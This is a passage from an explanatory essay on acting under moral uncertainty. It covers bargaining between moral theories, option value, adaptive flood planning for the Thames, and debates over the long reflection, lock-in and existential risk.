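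The result also depends on how choices are grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with equal credence in two theories who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose the utilitarian theory favours killing by 1 unit and reducing extinction risk by 10, while common-sense morality favours not killing by 10 and helping homeless people by 1. If the representatives settle both choices together, each can get the result worth 10 by giving up the one worth 1. If they settle the choices separately, neither has anything to trade, and the formula recommends a coin toss for each choice. The two tosses together give each side an average of 5.5 units.

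Kaczmarek and colleagues say that people should group together everything they can decide now. This works sensibly in this case, but a foundation's board can choose whether to decide on one grant or on a ten-year plan, so whoever sets the agenda can influence the result.

### Giving each theory its own money

Lloyd proposes that each theory's representative own a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and be free to spend or trade it. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and no trade, the money is split 60/40, even if returns are constant. The representatives can also trade labour for money. If one theory favours climate research and another favours donations to global health, the climate representative could get more of the person's working hours by letting the global health representative have the wages.

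This approach allows the trades between years that fixed budgets rule out. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories have equal credence, and there are 100 units of money to spend now and another 100 later. The best option available now is very valuable on the first theory, and the best option available later is very valuable on the second. If each theory's representative spends half the money each time, the outcome is worth 750 on either theory. It is worth 1,100 on either theory if the first theory's representative controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later.

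Kaczmarek and colleagues combine ownership with Nash's formula. Each theory's own share serves as the disagreement point, and the formula sets the terms of trade. In their example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which implies she should pay for fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them and implies she should pay for contraception. If she splits her money, the two gifts cancel out and achieve nothing on either theory. Malaria nets are better than nothing on both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to spend all the money on nets.

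Real funders could face a milder form of this problem, since faster scientific progress might create some of the dangers that a programme on catastrophic risk is meant to prevent. A funder that allocates money to each worldview separately could miss this conflict. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* presents internal bargaining as a justification for something like worldview diversification, but this depends on representatives looking for such agreements.

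One weakness of ownership is that a theory's share stays the same even if its stakes become a hundred times larger. Lloyd replies that comparisons of stakes between theories are meaningless. That seems too strong, because some theories, such as the total and person-affecting views, share a common unit. In the earlier extinction example, someone with 2 per cent credence in the total view would spend only 2 per cent of the budget according to that view, although it implies a benefit 100 times the cost.

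Agreements over time are also fragile. Lloyd thinks people shouldn't be bound by credences they have given up, so he recalculates past agreements as if people had always held their present credences. A manager who lends money in year 1 could lose part of the repayment if the funder loses confidence in that manager's worldview by year 2. This is reasonable for an individual weighing their own beliefs, but it would make managers in an organisation reluctant to lend.

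### Who decides what counts as a worldview?

All these procedures start from a list of theories or worldviews, and the list affects the result. Lloyd cites research finding that when people are offered four bond funds and one stock fund, many put four-fifths of their money into bonds, but many put four-fifths into stocks when the numbers of funds are reversed.

A foundation could make the same mistake. If it gives equal shares to human welfare, animal welfare and the distant future, human welfare gets a third of the money. If it first splits the money equally between the present and the distant future, and then splits the present's half equally between humans and animals, human welfare gets a quarter.

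Setting shares by credence mostly avoids this, because splitting a worldview in two also splits its credence. But Kaczmarek and colleagues divide the gains from trade using a version of Nash's formula that ignores credences. Suppose two representatives share 12 units of gain, 6 each. If advocates of one theory present it as two theories with identical aims, the formula multiplies three gains instead of two, and their side gets 8 units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version is harder to manipulate in this way, because each copy would have only half the original's credence.

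The philosopher Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, argues that the usual categories are badly drawn. He describes Open Philanthropy's as a focus on the distant future, a focus on the present that includes animals, and a focus on the present that includes only humans. He sees no good philosophical basis for the last of these, which is the one that supports global health charities. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering soon has little reason to leave out animals. He proposes three replacements:

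- *Pure suffering reduction*, which would mainly support work on animal welfare.
- *Reliable global capacity growth*, which would support health charities because healthy people go on to contribute to the world in many ways.
- *High-impact long shots*, such as work to prevent human extinction.

Under this scheme, the choice between worldviews depends less on whether animals or future people matter than on how far to trust speculative estimates of expected value and how much indirect benefit human lives produce. Chappell thinks it is more reasonable to be unsure about these last two questions.

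Chappell presents the change as conservative in practice, but it would redirect some money. Care for the elderly adds little to future capacity, so it would have to compete with animal welfare as a way to reduce suffering. If someone found a reliable way to raise birth rates, it would compete with malaria nets for funding. One commenter objected that a funder interested in capacity should favour people with more ability to contribute, and so might stop helping those in extreme poverty. Chappell replied that the cost of saving a life varies more than people's ability to contribute does, so the poorest countries may still offer the best opportunities.

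Another commenter pointed out that many people support health charities because they think saving human lives is valuable in itself, and that none of the new categories represents this view. Chappell answered that he wanted to include only views he thinks are well justified, and that most people's reasons for giving don't form a coherent position.

Chappell would include a worldview only if it withstands philosophical criticism, while his critics give more weight to what people care about. His standard suits private donors who are trying to work out their own values, but it suits governments less well because they spend money that belongs to people with many different worldviews. Those people could fairly object if officials excluded their worldviews for failing that test.

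## When is it wise to keep options open?

Some choices, unlike a funder's budget, cannot be split among worldviews. If a regulator with a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours the ageing drug approves it and a billion people take it, the regulator has acted entirely on that theory. Before approving the drug, the regulator can delay the decision and try to learn more. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

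### What waiting can buy

Economists developed the idea to deal with threats to wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied choices that people cannot undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The city could delay the road and still build it the next year, but it could not get the old forest back after building.

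Suppose an irreversible act yields 100 if one theory is true and −100 if its rival is true, while not acting yields 0. The decision-maker has a credence of 0.6 in the first theory and can wait, but would lose 5 by doing so.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) | 20 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 | 55 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 20 − 5 | 15 |

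Waiting is worthwhile if it reveals whether the act would be harmful, because someone who learns that it would be can decline to do it. Avoiding a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 is worth 40, so waiting for this information is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is below 40. Someone who waits and learns nothing loses 5 from the delay and still faces the same gamble.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Write E for the expected value. Leaving aside what waiting costs,

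option value = E[value of the better choice] − value of the choice with the better E

In the example this is 60 − 20 = 40. It can never be negative, because people who choose after learning cannot do worse on average than people who choose before. It also doesn't depend on people disliking risk. An analyst who replaces the uncertain values with their averages sees only that 20 is more than 0 and recommends acting. Fisher admits that he and generations of other economists had done this.

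Real evidence is rarely conclusive. If a study gives the right answer with probability q, and the decision-maker acts only on a favourable result, waiting for the study is worth 100q − 45. Waiting beats acting now only if the study is right more than 65 per cent of the time. A study that is right 55 per cent of the time wouldn't change the decision, since acting would still have a positive expected value after an unfavourable result.

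Irreversibility also comes in degrees. As *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, the effects of an action may fade on their own, or people may be able to reverse them with some effort. If undoing the mistake limited the loss to 10 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 56, slightly more than waiting. Delay can also mean missing the opportunity. Even if waiting would reveal the truth, a 60 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime reduces the value of waiting to 0.4 × 60 − 5 = 19.

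Few studies have measured option value in practice, and those reviewed in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* disagree about its importance. Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people placed a much higher value on learning. Their answers implied that they would give up a year in which to learn more only if compensated with over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

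*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theoretical case for caution applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

The forest example is unusually simple because only one of the two choices is irreversible. With climate change, governments can't recover money they spend on cutting emissions, but they can't quickly reverse warming either. Postponing the cuts keeps the money available but gives up the chance of a cooler world. Neither policy keeps every option open, so a planner has to decide which options are worth keeping.

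### Setting switching points in advance

A government can act now and leave later decisions open. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes plans that combine a long-term vision and immediate actions with a framework for deciding what to do later. The planner works out in advance which policies could follow which, rather than picking one policy for the century.

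*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) defines an *adaptation tipping point* as the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives. Planners identify these points and the actions that could follow, and often draw the possible routes as a metro map. They also choose signals for when to switch actions or reconsider.

A signal has to come early enough for people to respond. Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by half a centimetre a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres, but at one centimetre a year it has to start at 30. A planner who sets the signal at 40 and then sees the sea rise at the faster rate will finish the new wall ten years late.

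London's flood planning is a real example of keeping options open. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks sea level, the number of homes and the state of the defences every five years, and updates its plan for the Thames estuary every ten. The Thames Barrier's steel gates protect London from tidal surges. The agency must decide what to do about the barrier by 2040, and the chosen solution should be in place by 2070.

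One warning sign is how often the gates close. The Environment Agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would significantly affect maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Its operations staff and outside engineers worked out the figure between 2003 and 2009.

The Environment Agency has already changed its plan for the Thames Estuary in response to evidence. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision about the barrier itself from 2050 to 2040. In 2012 the agency had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When a review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, it kept the others open as well, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend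 Reach. If the agency had committed to Long Reach in 2012, it would have gained little from that review.

But the signals may have come too late. Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. The engineering institution IET, citing the same report, gives a cost of at least £20 billion. The plan allows 30 years between choosing a solution and having it in place. If the work takes that long, a replacement by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one by 2050 required a decision by 2020. Some of the 30 years may be slack, and the agency already intends to reassess all the options by 2030.

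Planning every path in advance soon becomes unmanageable. In *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) set out a formal version of such planning, in which the planner makes one decision now and prepares a later decision for each way events might unfold. It needs no probabilities, but with three possible developments at each of six later stages, the planner has 729 paths to prepare for. They therefore also propose looking only one stage ahead and planning again at each stage.

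Keeping options open works best when the warning signs appear well before the damage and people can agree on what they mean. Planners can see sea-level rise coming decades ahead. They would have only a few years' warning of Hanson's next growth mode, and clear evidence about the damage from severe warming might arrive only with the warming. Moral questions are harder still, because no measurement of the estuary could show a planner that the total view is correct.

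### Safety first, then the large moral questions

In *The Precipice*, published in 2020, Toby Ord proposes that humanity deal with moral uncertainty by taking its time. He divides the future into three stages:

1. **Existential security.** People bring the risk of an existential catastrophe down to a low level and make sure it stays low. Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six.
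2. **The long reflection.** People work out what kind of future would be best, while avoiding choices that would close off large parts of it.
3. **Achieving humanity's potential.** People act on what they have concluded.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea of the long reflection with Ord, defends it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Everyday life, politics and science would continue during this period, but people would postpone choices that their successors might be unable to reverse, such as settling other star systems or permanently redesigning human nature.

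These proposals respond to the danger of lock-in. In the past, rulers died, and their successors reinterpreted or abandoned their aims. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a founder's aims, those aims have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations. In a 2022 paper on AI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could remove this limit on how long aims last. An institution could store an exact record of its goals and use AI systems to pursue them for millions of years. If the chance of losing the goals fell to one in a million per generation, the goals would probably survive for more than ten million years.

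Since 2025, MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group, have put more weight on the quality of the future than on survival. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that much longer lives, control over the design of later generations, and institutions run by AI could each make early decisions last. Forethought considers early lock-in a major obstacle to a very good future because it could stop later generations from creating one even if nearly all of them wanted to.

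MacAskill has also revised his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In 2022 he put its expected value at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These are personal judgements. If, for example, survival alone brings 5 per cent of the achievable value, raising this to 10 per cent does as much good as doubling the chance of survival.

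He now describes the state to aim for as *viatopia*, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe and many moral outlooks, make large decisions carefully, and keep many possible futures open. This is less demanding than a blueprint for utopia, because people who disagree about which future is best might still agree on these conditions. It is also vaguer, because people could accept all the conditions and still disagree about whether a particular policy, such as licensing the ageing drug, keeps society on track.

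### What does delay cost?

If people can use distant stars to support good lives, every year they wait is a year in which nobody lives those lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a paper from 2003, calculates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies costs the potential for about 100 trillion human lives, even on a conservative estimate. This might look like an argument for hurrying. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety, because the resources last so long:

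- Suppose people could use the resources for a billion years, and each year would be equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 per cent of the total.
- Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction also loses 1 per cent of the total.
- Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

By the same arithmetic, a long reflection of 10,000 years would cost only 0.001 per cent. The danger that something goes wrong in the meantime is much more expensive:

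| Risk of catastrophe per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 6 | about 1 in 80 million |

With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, reflection would have to improve the expected value of the future by about 10.5 per cent to make up for the chance that humanity doesn't survive it. That is a modest improvement if the alternative is a future worth 5 per cent of what it could be. At Ord's one in six, humanity would almost certainly not survive to act on the conclusions, which is why he puts safety first. The table attributes all of the risk to waiting. If the same dangers would threaten people who acted immediately, only the extra risk from waiting counts. For example, settling other stars might reduce the danger from a local disaster, and a society that postpones settlement goes without that protection while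 it waits.

In his comparison, Bostrom counted future people's lives as much as anyone's, but he noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view. If a technology could give everyone alive a much longer and better life, delaying it by a century would lose one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, which is negligible on the total view. But nearly everyone now alive would die before the technology arrived, so on a person-affecting view the delay would lose almost the whole benefit. On that view, people might reasonably accept a substantial risk of disaster to avoid the wait.

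### Is the danger temporary?

Even on the total view, Bostrom's figure depends on people surviving for a very long time after the present danger. Writers on the subject often assume that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this model, risk is high now because people have gained power faster than wisdom, but it will fall to a very low level if they survive the next few centuries.

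David Thorstad, who wrote with Mogensen on robust satisficing, has worked out how much depends on this assumption, notably in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper from 2023. In his simplest model, every century is worth v to those who survive it and brings the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)^2 v + … = v/r

Suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it gains

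f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing all of this century's danger is worth exactly one century of life, however dangerous the world is. A higher risk per century means there is more danger to remove now, but it also shortens the future people gain by surviving, and the two effects cancel out. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, a reduction of one percentage point removes a twentieth of the danger and so gains a twentieth of a century, or five years. Bostrom's assumptions gave 10 million years for a reduction of the same size.

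If the danger is temporary, the figures change completely. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, with the value of one century set to 1:

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | Later risk 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 |

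So the reduction is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and risk falls very steeply afterwards. If later risk falls to 1 in 10,000, someone who expects 20 dangerous centuries should value the reduction about one-seventieth as much as someone who expects only one. If later risk falls only to 1 in 100, the reduction is worth at most two centuries.

Future centuries might also be worth more than this one. If their value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the reduction is worth 4.5 even when the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever. That is 45 times the figure without growth, but still far below Bostrom's.

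Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting a steep fall in risk are weak. People may become wiser, but nobody has shown that they will become wise enough to cut the risk a thousandfold or more. Settlements on other planets would protect against an asteroid, but much less against dangers that could spread between them. And if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, new inventions may keep the danger high.

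An obvious reply is to average over the models. Someone with only 1 per cent credence in the most favourable case in the table, and 99 per cent in constant risk, gets an expected gain of about 2.1, 21 times the gain under constant risk alone. But nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case, so it has the same weakness as the other averages that depended on one optimistic model. Thorstad's arithmetic shows that present danger by itself cannot justify astronomical figures. It doesn't show that reducing the risk is a bad use of resources, because an effort that saves existing people can be worthwhile even without a long future.

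The long reflection depends on the same assumption. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, people have about an 11 per cent chance of completing even a thousand years of it.

### Could people use the time well?

Hanson attacked the long reflection in a 2021 blog post. Ordinary decisions by many people add up, and within a few decades they can change a society so deeply that going back would be extremely hard. Preventing irreversible change for centuries would therefore mean controlling much of ordinary life, which Hanson thinks would take a strong and strict world government. Such a government might be reluctant to give up its power when the reflection ended.

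MacAskill acknowledges that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He would accept rules that protect free debate and limit the concentration of power. That is a reasonable aim, but a rule strong enough to stop every group from seizing control needs enforcers, who could seize control themselves.

A narrower agreement, such as a 50-year ban on claiming other star systems, would need much less policing. It would also expire unless people renewed it, so a bad rule would do less lasting harm. But the agreement would still fail if one party broke away. If 200 states each have a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement through each decade, the chance that all of them keep to it for a century is only about 14 per cent. This assumes that nobody punishes or stops a state that breaks the agreement, which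 is why proposals of this kind so often come to require stronger enforcement.

Reflection also has to improve people's judgement. In the worked case, waiting was worthwhile only if the resulting evidence was right more than 65 per cent of the time, and nobody can measure how often moral reflection leads to the right answer. Forethought expects advanced AI to become better than people at moral reasoning, and perhaps to let each person simulate millions of years of thought. But people who start from different moral views might still reach different conclusions, even if they reason without mistakes.

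Decision-makers may not want open-ended advice. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that endless moral reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead, and buy the present anyway.

Past moral progress offers some encouragement, because many societies have rejected slavery and extended rights to women. But Forethought considers several explanations for this progress that would give little reason to expect more. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded conformity. People who grew up with modern values will also tend to see the path towards them as progress. And many past reforms happened because the victims protested and organised, which neither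 chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could do.

These doubts are serious, but they don't favour acting now. If people would judge badly after centuries of thought, they probably judge at least as badly today. The critics' case is stronger when delay gives power to people with worse values, or when the institutions that protect the delay make mistakes harder to correct.

Waiting also favors some worldviews over others. Forethought notes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which comes to more than 7 trillion over a century. For someone who thinks this is a moral catastrophe, a century of delay would be one of the worst things people have ever done. A defender can answer that the long reflection postpones only irreversible choices, and that a country can end factory farming now and bring it back later if ending it proves to be a mistake. This reply works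 for reversible policies, but it doesn't help someone who expects future lives to be mostly bad, because the plan's first step is to secure humanity's survival.

The ageing drug is a difficult case because both licensing it and delaying it have permanent effects. Suppose 40 million people die each year who could each have lived another 40 years on the drug. Delaying it for a ten-year trial would then lose 16 billion years of life. A person-affecting regulator should accept that loss only if the trial has a good chance of preventing a larger loss to people already alive. A regulator who holds the total view also counts everyone born over the following centuries, and so has far more to gain from the trial, provided that ten years is long enough to learn how the drug affects birth rates.
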